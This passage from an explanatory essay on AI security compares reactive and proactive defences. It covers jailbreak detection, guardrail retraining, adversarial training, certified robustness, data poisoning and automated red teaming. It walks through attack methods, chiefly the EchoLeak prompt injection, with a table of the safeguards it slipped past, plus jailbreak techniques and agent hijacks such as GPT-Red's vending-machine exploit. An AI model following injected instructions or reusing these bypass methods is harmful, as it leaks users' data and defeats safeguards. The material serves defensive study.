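A reactive defender can also do better than a proactive one, because the proactive defender has to guess what the attacker wants. Suppose a star-shaped graph has ten equally defensible edges, each leading from the start to a different target, and only one target is worth anything to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one can only give each edge a tenth of the budget. Each attack then costs the attacker a tenth of what it would if the defender had known the target and spent the whole budget on that edge, so the attacker's return is ten times higher. With a hundred targets, it would be a hundred times higher.

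The reactive defender loses the first round completely, and the attacker pays nothing. The defender then moves the whole budget to the edge the attacker just used, so the attacker pays 1 in every later round. Over 100 attacks on the valuable target, the attacker pays 99 in total against the reactive defender and 10 against the defender who spread the budget.

Real attackers may also overlook weaknesses. Barth and colleagues imagine a software company that finds five equally severe flaws in its product. A proactive company would work equally hard on all five, while a reactive one could concentrate on the flaw that attackers are exploiting.

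These results depend on three conditions. First, the defender must be able to survive each attack, because otherwise he cannot use what he learned in the next round. Most companies survive the theft of some credit card numbers, for example. Second, he must be able to move his budget freely, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewalls to databases. A defender who has to replace a fingerprint sensor at every door cannot do this. AI systems may fail either of these first two conditions. Third, the defender must be able to see the attacks, which Barth and colleagues assume he can do with monitoring tools.

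The result is also limited by its comparison with a *fixed* defence, since few proactive defenders make one plan and never revise it. Barth and colleagues report qualitatively the same results if the proactive defender may reallocate a set number of times. The comparison does not cover a defender who both anticipates attacks and learns from them.

### Blocking, retraining and removal

The model shows where to move effort after an attack, but not how to use it. The shallowest response is to block the exact input the attacker used. A deeper one is to retrain the classifier on that input and variants of it. The deepest is to find and remove the flaw that made the whole class of attack possible.

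Blocking known attacks is quick and easy, and it rarely stops legitimate inputs. Filters used fingerprints to block image spam this way until spammers added noise to the images. Retraining should also catch the noisy copies if the training data include enough of them. Both responses require the defender to notice the attack, which is often the difficult part in machine learning because a fooled classifier raises no error.

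### Noticing new attacks

Honeypots help because they attract attacks to a place where no real user gets hurt. They only catch attackers who target them, so defenders also need to watch their live traffic.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a jailbreak detector gets when nobody updates it. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The decline in a live service may differ, because part of the dataset is a reconstruction. They sampled many of the jailbreaks from archived pages of a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and treated the votes as a measure of how often people used them.

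A defender can look for such drift automatically. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses to update its *guardrail*, a small classifier that screens what goes into and comes out of a customer's language model. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance to the ten most similar conversations in the training data. A conversation counts as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training conversations. The system groups unfamiliar conversations by similarity and alerts the security team once a group reaches 30.

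The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, an innocent change in what customers talk about, or noise. People have to check because drift detection flags anything unusual, and much of that is harmless. The threshold of 30 limits false alarms, but an attack used only a few times will not trigger an alarm, however serious it is, so the company has to rely on customers or researchers to report it. Sangfor does not rely on drift detection at all to find new jailbreak techniques. It collects those by hand from customer feedback, its own simulated attacks, research papers and security forums.

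Piet and colleagues tried to check suspicious prompts automatically. Their method, Active Monitoring, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries, attaches it to several other requests known to be harmful, and tests whether a language model answers them. If the model does, the wording is a working jailbreak, whatever it looks like. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, many more than their regularly retrained detector. But it caught some machine-generated jailbreaks that were unlike anything in the training data and that the retrained detector missed. They recommend using it to bring possible new threats to human analysts, but think it wrongly flags too many harmless prompts to drive retraining without human supervision.

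### Retraining from a single example

If a defender has to collect thousands of examples of an attack before retraining, the attacker has a long time to use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could learn from a single example, because attackers had publicly broken even the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release.

The researchers protected three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) with a *guard*, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. They attacked these systems with six published jailbreak methods. One writes the harmful request in a simple cipher, another fills the prompt with invented examples of the model complying, and a third leads the conversation towards the forbidden topic over several turns. They also made a variant of each method that the defender would not see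 in advance. For example, the cipher attack originally used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the variant used Morse code.

The main technique is *jailbreak proliferation*. Given a successful jailbreak, another language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per method. Of the five defences that used the results, the best retrained the guard on the generated jailbreaks together with harmless prompts. With one example of each method, the retrained guard reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original methods and 93.6% for the variants. It refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

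Another of the five defences used a language model to write text patterns that a filter could match. This is close to blocking observed inputs. It was nearly as quick to learn, cutting the success of the original methods more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did much worse on the variants. For the retrained guard, the average success rate across original methods and variants was 12% without the generated examples and about 1.3% with all 1,000. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on imitations of the attack, so even this reactive method simulates attacks that nobody has made yet.

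The variants were fairly similar to the originals, so the experiment does not show whether such lessons carry over to new kinds of attack. Peng and colleagues also assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, and they warn that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. They consider rapid response inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause substantial harm, which is the first of Barth and colleagues' conditions in a different setting.

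### Later results on retraining

Piet and colleagues then tested whether the detector could stay current without anyone labelling new examples. Each week, they retrained it on the new prompts, using its own classifications as labels. It missed 4% of jailbreaks over the period without retraining and 0.3% with weekly retraining, while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts in both cases. Retraining on its own labels worked as well as retraining with human labels for every past prompt.

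Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks in the dataset changed slowly. When a new jailbreak resembles last week's, the detector labels it correctly and learns its new features before they change again. The method fails on a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. Attackers write some of the prompts, so they could cause such mistakes deliberately and poison the detector when it retrains on live traffic. The experiment does not test this. It assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it, and it covers only single-message jailbreaks written by hand.

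*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports more varied results. Its guard updates itself when it encounters unfamiliar jailbreaks, and it needed between 2 and 38 rounds of updating to reach its best performance against each type, with a median of 2. More complex jailbreaks took longer, and the guard's performance against them often levelled off lower. A company facing one of these harder attacks therefore cannot count on the median speed.

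How fast a defender must respond depends on what attackers can do in the meantime. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A real misuser might need only a few answers a day, because he is busy with other parts of his plan. A paid tester with a prepared list of questions could ask them all in one sitting, which would make the patching look useless. The proposed test therefore applies the patch after 24 hours or once the tester has asked as many questions as a real misuser could benefit from in a day, whichever comes first.

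Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its guardrail mainly through the system that Ming and colleagues describe, so the evidence comes from a product in use. The system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. It begins when the security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model works out the rules for disguising a request, such as how to rewrite it in classical Chinese, and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. If only the harmful requests were disguised, the guardrail might learn to block anyone who wrote in classical Chinese. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, and the system selects from them based on the current guardrail's mistakes. On an unfamiliar threat, the guardrail tends to err in one direction,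 blocking either too much or too little.

In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. This is a good result, but the company is reporting on its own product and employs some of the authors. The company also set the pass mark, and passing it shows that the new guardrail handles the threat as the company understood it, while an attacker may already be working on a variant.

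### Removing a class of flaw

Ordinary software offers the clearest example of the deepest kind of lesson. A programmer's mistake in C or C++ can let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Attackers exploit these memory-safety flaws to steal data or take control of a device. For years, engineers found and patched them one at a time. Around 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing new code in languages that prevent these mistakes, such as Rust. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks its memory rules.

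Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws has also fallen, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the smaller share isn't simply due to an increase in other flaws. Google had counted 27 memory-safety flaws by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%.

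Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, and Google models the number left as decaying exponentially. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code retains *e*^(−5/2.5), or about 14%, of its original flaws, so new code has 7.4 times as many per line. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, and once new code stops adding them, the total falls even though the old code is still in use.

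Rust has not completely eliminated memory-safety flaws. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not fully check what programmers do. In 2025 the team found a memory-safety flaw in one of these sections shortly before release. Vander Stoep uses this one flaw in five million lines of Rust to estimate a density of 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is little evidence for an estimate, but even ten would leave the density 500 times lower than for C and C++. The flaw would not have been exploitable on most devices, because an older protection in Android's memory allocator blocked it.

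The Android team used what it learned from thousands of past flaws to change how it designs new code. The Pixel phone's modem, however, runs its own C and C++ code. Google's security researchers had catalogued more than two dozen flaws in modems of this type, but Jacobs reports in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that patching them did not change the underlying risk. A full rewrite was unrealistic, so Google replaced one exposed component, which reads internet address data from outside, with a version in Rust.

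### What removal would mean in machine learning

The Rust compiler can enforce memory safety because the property has an exact definition. It checks the source code before the program runs, and the result covers inputs that no one has tried. A comparable standard for machine learning would require a design that rules out a whole class of attack and a way for developers to verify this without relying on a sample of attacks.

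Retraining does not meet this standard, however low the measured attack success rate. The 99.6% reduction that Peng and colleagues found covers only the attacks they tested, and Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies to the rest. Most of the relevant properties also have no exact definition. No one can specify every picture that a person would recognise as a stop sign, so no compiler could check that a classifier recognises them all.

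Developers can remove some narrow classes of attack. Disabling image input prevents attacks through images. A system that checks a face and a fingerprint can require a match on both, so one perfect fake is no longer enough. Both measures change the system around the model without changing what the model has learned.

Android's gradual improvement may also be hard to reproduce in machine learning, because it depended on old code staying in place while people found its remaining flaws. A developer who trains a new model replaces all the learned parameters at once, so fixes to the previous model may not carry over.

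*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by restricting what the form accepts. Language models, however, receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, and ordinary language has no fixed structure to check. Eliminating prompt injection would require a system in which outside text either cannot act as an instruction or does no damage when obeyed.

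### EchoLeak from report to fix

EchoLeak is a well-documented case of a company responding to a prompt injection. Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outside attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and send some of the documents' contents to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

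As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the attack got past a series of safeguards:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | The link used a less common notation that the filter did not recognise |
| The need for a user to click on a link | The address belonged to an image, which the chat window loaded automatically |
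| A rule against loading images from unapproved sites | The request went through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address |

The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee might have noticed nothing except a broken image. An attack this hard to notice undermines the assumption that a reactive defender can see what attackers do.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made initial repairs in the spring and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim Labs published its research. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real target, so the repair was, strictly speaking, proactive, though it responded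 to a working attack on a product already in use.

Microsoft's changes included removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content. It reportedly also added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Removing links and images blocks one attack route. Excluding outside messages is a more fundamental defense, because Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads, but it also makes Copilot less useful.

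EchoLeak belongs to a class of attack that has survived. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system can access private data, is exposed to an attacker's text, and can send data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* similarly attributes the flaw to design weaknesses typical of assistants that retrieve documents. The makers of those dozen products could therefore have learned the same lesson earlier, each from its own version of the attack.

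### How organisations share lessons

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public register that numbers known software flaws. The number lets Microsoft, its customers and outside researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. This works well for a flaw in one product that one company can fix. But a developer of a different email assistant has no reason to look up a Copilot flaw, and Microsoft's fix doesn't protect that developer's product.

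A catalogue of attack techniques is more useful to a designer. MITRE, the US non-profit that created the CVE list, maintains a public one for AI systems called ATLAS, which includes case studies. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or extracting data. A designer can check which techniques would work against his own system, and so use other people's incidents to decide which attacks to simulate.

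Reddy and Gujral do something similar for EchoLeak. They match each step of the attack to US government security controls and to entries in the lists of common weaknesses published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. In one step, EchoLeak tricked a trusted Teams server into fetching an address of the attacker's choice. This type of attack has its own entry in OWASP's 2021 list for web applications, so a designer who knew only the older literature could have anticipated that step.

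Researchers also share data. Ming and colleagues released nine test sets covering six of the threats their guardrail had faced, and Piet and colleagues published their collection of dated jailbreaks. Attackers also share what they learn. Much of the Piet collection comes from JailbreakChat, the voting website, which listed the most popular jailbreaks near the top. Attackers and defenders both learn from a published flaw, but defenders had the advantage with EchoLeak because Aim Labs released the details only after Microsoft had fixed it.

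## The case for modelling attacks before anyone makes them

Even the fastest response to a new attack can't start until someone finds an example of it. This was true even for Peng and colleagues, who needed only one example of each jailbreak method. A defender with an adversary model can sometimes prepare before an example is found, by searching the attacker's options and defending against the most damaging one.

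An attacker may have far too many options to test one by one. A spammer who can add any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has about 4 × 10^61 choices. But if the filter is linear, as in the 2014 spam experiment, the spammer can find the best choice just by sorting the vocabulary by weight. Much of the research on this approach involves looking for similar shortcuts for more complicated models, or for proofs that cover every option without a search.

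### A spam filter that expects disguises

According to Biggio and Roli, the first classifier designed to resist evasion in this way appeared in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The paper treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides gain and lose points. The spammer gains 20 points when a message gets through and loses one for each word he adds, so he will add about 20 words at most. The filter's owner gains a point for each correct decision and loses a point for each spam message missed. He loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment.

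The filter uses naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a message. The simulated spammer looks for the cheapest set of added words that brings the total below the filter's threshold. If adding them would cost more than he would gain, he sends the message unchanged.

Dalvi and colleagues then recompute the probability that a spam message would look like the one that has just arrived. For a message *x*′, the new probability is

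*P*_A(*x*′ | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

A message full of innocent words may be very unlikely to appear in ordinary spam, yet be exactly what several common advertisements would look like if spammers disguised them in the easiest way. The new filter can block such a message even if no spammer has ever sent one.

They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

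| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed 94 messages when none were disguised, so the new filter restored the original performance against added words. It blocked at most one legitimate message. However, the test favours the defence, because the simulated spammer does exactly what the filter's designers expect and assumes that they have not anticipated him.

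Biggio and Roli's description of the method as repeated retraining on simulated attacks applies only to a further experiment, in which the game continued for many rounds. In each round the spammer chose new words to add, and the researchers trained a new model on the disguised messages. The two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Once innocent words had appeared in enough spam, the retrained model stopped treating them as innocent, so the spammer switched to others. The abandoned words then disappeared from spam and began to look innocent again, so the spammer went back to them. Dalvi and colleagues found that the filter's average score alternated between two values. Barth and colleagues later warned against this kind of overreaction to the latest attack.

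Other researchers used game theory to look for stable solutions, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. They proved that such solutions exist for some games if each player knows everything about the other. Biggio and Roli point out that these methods may also need too many simulated attacks to be practical when the data have many features.

### Training for the worst allowed change

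Robust optimisation, the basis of robust learning, needs less detail about the attacker. The designer doesn't have to estimate what an attacker gains or pays, only to state a limit on how far he can change an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

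Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. The set *S* contains the allowed changes, and *δ* is one of them. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is.

The maximum inside the brackets is the *inner problem*, in which the attacker looks for the most harmful allowed change to a given input. The minimum is the *outer problem*, in which the designer chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that change. The attacker chooses *δ* with the parameters already fixed, so this is a white-box attack. If the worst loss for an input is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model on that input, whatever search method the attacker uses.

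This guarantee covers only attacks in *S*. For images, researchers usually define *S* by letting each pixel change slightly, as a rough substitute for requiring that the picture look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for broader measures of visual similarity. Attacks outside *S*, such as rotating the picture, need separate consideration.

### A linear example

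The inner problem can be solved by hand for a linear classifier with two features. Suppose the classifier's weights are (2, −1) and it accepts an input as legitimate if the score is above zero. The input (1, 1) has a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 should lower the first feature, whose weight is positive, and raise the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes (0.8, 1.2) and the score falls to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The classifier is still correct, and because this is the worst case, no other change within the limit can make it wrong. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 1.4) and the score falls to 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, which flips the decision.

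If an attacker can change each feature by at most *ε*, the worst score is 1 − 3*ε*, where 3 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The decision flips once *ε* exceeds one third. To protect the classifier, a designer can try to reduce that sum during training while keeping the score without an attack high.

Other limits on the attacker lead to other formulas. The limit might apply to the total size of all the changes, or to the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. The table compares the three cases at *ε* = 0.4.

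| Limit on the attacker | His best move | Worst score | What training should keep small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on each feature | Change both features fully | −0.2 | Sum of the weights' sizes (3) |
| 0.4 in total | Spend everything on the first feature | 0.2 | Largest weight (2) |
| 0.4 in straight-line distance | Change both, the first more than the second | 0.11 | Length of the weight vector (√5, about 2.24) |

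Statisticians already knew the quantities in the last column as *regularisers*, penalties on large weights that developers add to the training objective, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. According to Biggio and Roli, Xu and colleagues showed that for linear support vector machines, training against the worst bounded change is the same problem as ordinary training with such a penalty. Each regulariser therefore corresponds to one assumed kind of disturbance, so a developer who picks one out of habit is unknowingly assuming a particular kind of attack.

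The choice can matter a great deal for a spam filter. Suppose a message contains 11 suspicious words and has a score of 5. If one word has a weight of 4 and the others 0.1 each, the spammer can remove four fifths of the score by garbling a single word. If the weights are equal, garbling one word removes only an eleventh. A spammer usually changes a few words completely, because garbling many would make the message unreadable, so the total budget in the table's second row fits this attack best. The matching penalty, on the largest weight, tends to spread the weights evenly. Penalising the sum of the weights tends to push many of them to zero and leave a few large ones, which makes the filter easier for this spammer to evade.

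Before 2010, designers had tried evening out the weights by rule of thumb. Biggio and Roli report that a penalty derived from the theory did significantly better in spam filtering and malware detection. For nonlinear models, similar penalties reduce the gradient, so a small change to the input changes the output less. But the gradient describes the model only near the original input, so larger changes may have effects it does not predict.

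### Adversarial training

In a deep network, the inner problem has no simple formula. Adversarial training therefore searches for a good attack on each training example. The version that Mądry and colleagues made standard works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and start each attack at a random point within the allowed range around its image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
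3. Reset any pixel that has gone beyond the limit to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original correct labels.
6. Repeat the whole process with a new batch, computing new attacks against the updated model.

The second and third steps are known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the linear example, a single large step would find the worst change, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so several small steps usually find a stronger attack. Taking more steps slows training. With seven steps per attack, each update takes eight gradient calculations instead of the usual one.

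The search might also stop at a change that is bad but far from the worst. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were all very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better, so a model robust to PGD should be robust to all of them. The results are reasonable evidence for this conjecture, but they can't rule out a rare change that is much worse.

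Their best network for handwritten digits correctly classified more than 89% of images under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the figure was 46%. They found that a network needed much more capacity to resist attack than to classify ordinary images. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

Progress on CIFAR-10 has since been considerable but slow. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74% accuracy on attacked pictures in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, while the best classifiers get nearly every unaltered picture right. They used the benchmark's standard test, in which four kinds of attack can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. They predicted that larger models and more data would bring robustness to a plateau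 near 90%, partly because some altered pictures no longer show their original class even to a person. After seven years, a barely visible change still defeated the best adversarially trained model on about one picture in four, in a test that allowed only this narrow kind of change.

### Proofs that cover every allowed change

Adversarial training produces a model that withstands the attacks found during training. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. If the proof is correct, even a more thorough search within that limit will not find a successful attack.

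One way to get such a proof is to calculate the full range of possible outputs. In the linear example with a limit of 0.2, each feature lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the answer is safe. Interval bound propagation extends this calculation to a network by passing ranges of values through it layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the method ignores how values in a layer depend on each other. For a large network, they can become so wide that the method fails to certify safe inputs.

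Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a method that scales to large networks because it does not look inside them. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common class. Its answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than the radius

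*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common class, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. The radius is a straight-line distance measured over all the pixels together.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the network assigns 90% of noisy copies to the top class. The runner-up then gets at most 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

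The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies around it only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies in any class cannot change much, whatever the network's outputs. A move of 0.32, half the radius in the example, could reduce the top class's share from 90% to 74% at worst. The share could fall to 50%, where another class might tie with it, only if the move reached 0.64.

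In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident only that the true probability was above about 0.99993. With the same noise, that bound gives a radius of about 1.9. A larger radius requires more noise, which also makes the picture harder to classify.

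These radii are small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has about 150,000 numbers. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over all of them moves each by less than half of one brightness step. The attacker could also change a single value by 0.64, which would be much more noticeable. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained correct, certified answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Such a certificate gives no protection against someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker changes the picture by far more than the certified distance.

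### Simulating poisoned training data

A designer can model poisoning in much the same way, but the order of play is reversed. In evasion, the attacker responds to a finished model, so his problem is the inner one. In poisoning, he acts first and the training program responds to the data he has supplied. Biggio and Roli write his problem as

max over *D*_c of *L*(*D*_val, *ŵ*), where *ŵ* minimises the training loss on *D*_tr together with *D*_c

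*D*_tr is the clean training data, and *D*_c is the set of samples the attacker adds. *D*_val is a separate set of clean data for measuring the damage. The inner problem is ordinary training on the poisoned data, which produces the parameters *ŵ*. The outer problem is to choose the added samples that make the trained model perform worst. To cause a particular mistake, such as reading a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker replaces the correct labels in *D*_val with the desired ones and minimises the loss.

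This two-level problem is much harder to solve than evasion because each change to the poisoned samples alters the trained model, so a direct search would have to retrain it each time. For simple models, researchers avoid this by using the equations that hold when training has finished to calculate how the parameters would shift if a poisoned sample changed slightly. Solving these equations is too slow and unstable for deep networks. Biggio and Roli's group therefore developed back-gradient poisoning, which traces the training steps in reverse to calculate how each poisoned sample affected the result.

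By simulating an attack, the designer can compare deleting outliers (data sanitisation) with giving them little weight (robust statistics). Suppose a network monitor learns the normal message size from five messages of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 kilobytes. The average and median are both 100. An attacker who adds one message of 700 kilobytes raises the average to 200 but the median only to 100.5. A sanitisation rule would probably delete the 700-kilobyte message as an outlier, though it might accept one of 130 kilobytes. An attacker who could add many 130-kilobyte messages would still shift the average, and eventually the median too.

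The designer can include sanitisation in the simulation by limiting the attacker to samples that the rule accepts. The two-level search then looks for the worst damage that these inconspicuous samples can do. Finding little damage is encouraging, but, as with PGD, a better search might find more.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) presents a provable defence against poisoned training data. The method divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Each sample is assigned to a part based only on its own contents, so adding a sample does not move any of the others. One poisoned sample can therefore corrupt only one model. Suppose 250 models vote on a road sign, with 150 for "stop" and 100 for "speed limit". Each corrupted model can move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". With 24 poisoned samples, the vote is at worst 126 to 124,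 so the answer is still "stop", whatever the samples contain.

The proof doesn't depend on the poisoned samples being unusual, so it also covers attacks that sanitisation would miss. But each model learns from only a small share of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi could certify the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples on the handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which is very few for a developer who collects training data from millions of web pages.

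### Automated attack search for language models

Language models make it harder to specify what an attacker can do. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it, so a limit on the number of changed words is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. Text also can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixel values can. A designer can still specify where the attacker can put text and what counts as success. For example, someone attacking an email assistant might control the body of one email and succeed if the assistant forwards a private file. A second language model can then search for text that makes the assistant do so.

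For years, people did most *red teaming*, the simulation of attacks to test a system's security, by hand. Automated searches tended either to find one trick that worked and repeat it, or to produce a wide variety of attacks that mostly failed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first generates a varied list of goals for the attacker, then trains a model to reach them. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to take ones similar to those that received a reward. Because each goal has a separate reward, the attacker cannot collect them all by repeating one trick.

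In December 2025, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained to write prompt injections against this agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond. The attacker then uses a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection, and repeats this process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from the public, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

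In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the search also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

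OpenAI published no success rates from before or after this update, so readers cannot tell how much safer the agent became. The company doubted anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection, and compared it to online scams.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published more detailed results in July 2026, when it introduced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful prompt injection or jailbreak. For prompt injections, a defender earns a reward for ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing the task. This resembles the minimax objective, with the attacker looking for the worst allowed input and the defenders adjusting to it.

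The attacker is usually allowed to alter only one item that the defender reads, such as a search result, an email or a few unimportant files. It cannot alter the user's instructions. It typically sees the user's latest message and can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. Automatic checks give no reward for an attack that breaks these rules. Without these checks, the attacker could earn rewards by editing parts of the conversation that no real outsider controls.

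To get enough variety, Wallace and colleagues converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web research, office work and programming. They found that an attacker training against one defender often settled on a narrow type of attack, but when it trained against several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one and adapt. An attack that worked on one model then often failed on others.

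Smaller experiments showed a cycle similar to the one Dalvi and colleagues had found. The attacker discovered a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, the attacker's success rate dropped, and the attacker found something new. Over these cycles, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, and the defender's resistance to separate test attacks rose fairly steadily. Defenders trained this way were also more robust than those trained against an attacker that did not learn.

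OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares the finished attacker with human testers on scenarios that came from an earlier public competition and were not used in the attacker's training. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make GPT-Red generally better than people, who may think of situations or types of attack that it would miss.

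GPT-Red also succeeded against a product in real use, a vending machine in OpenAI's office managed by a language model. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to reduce the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order.

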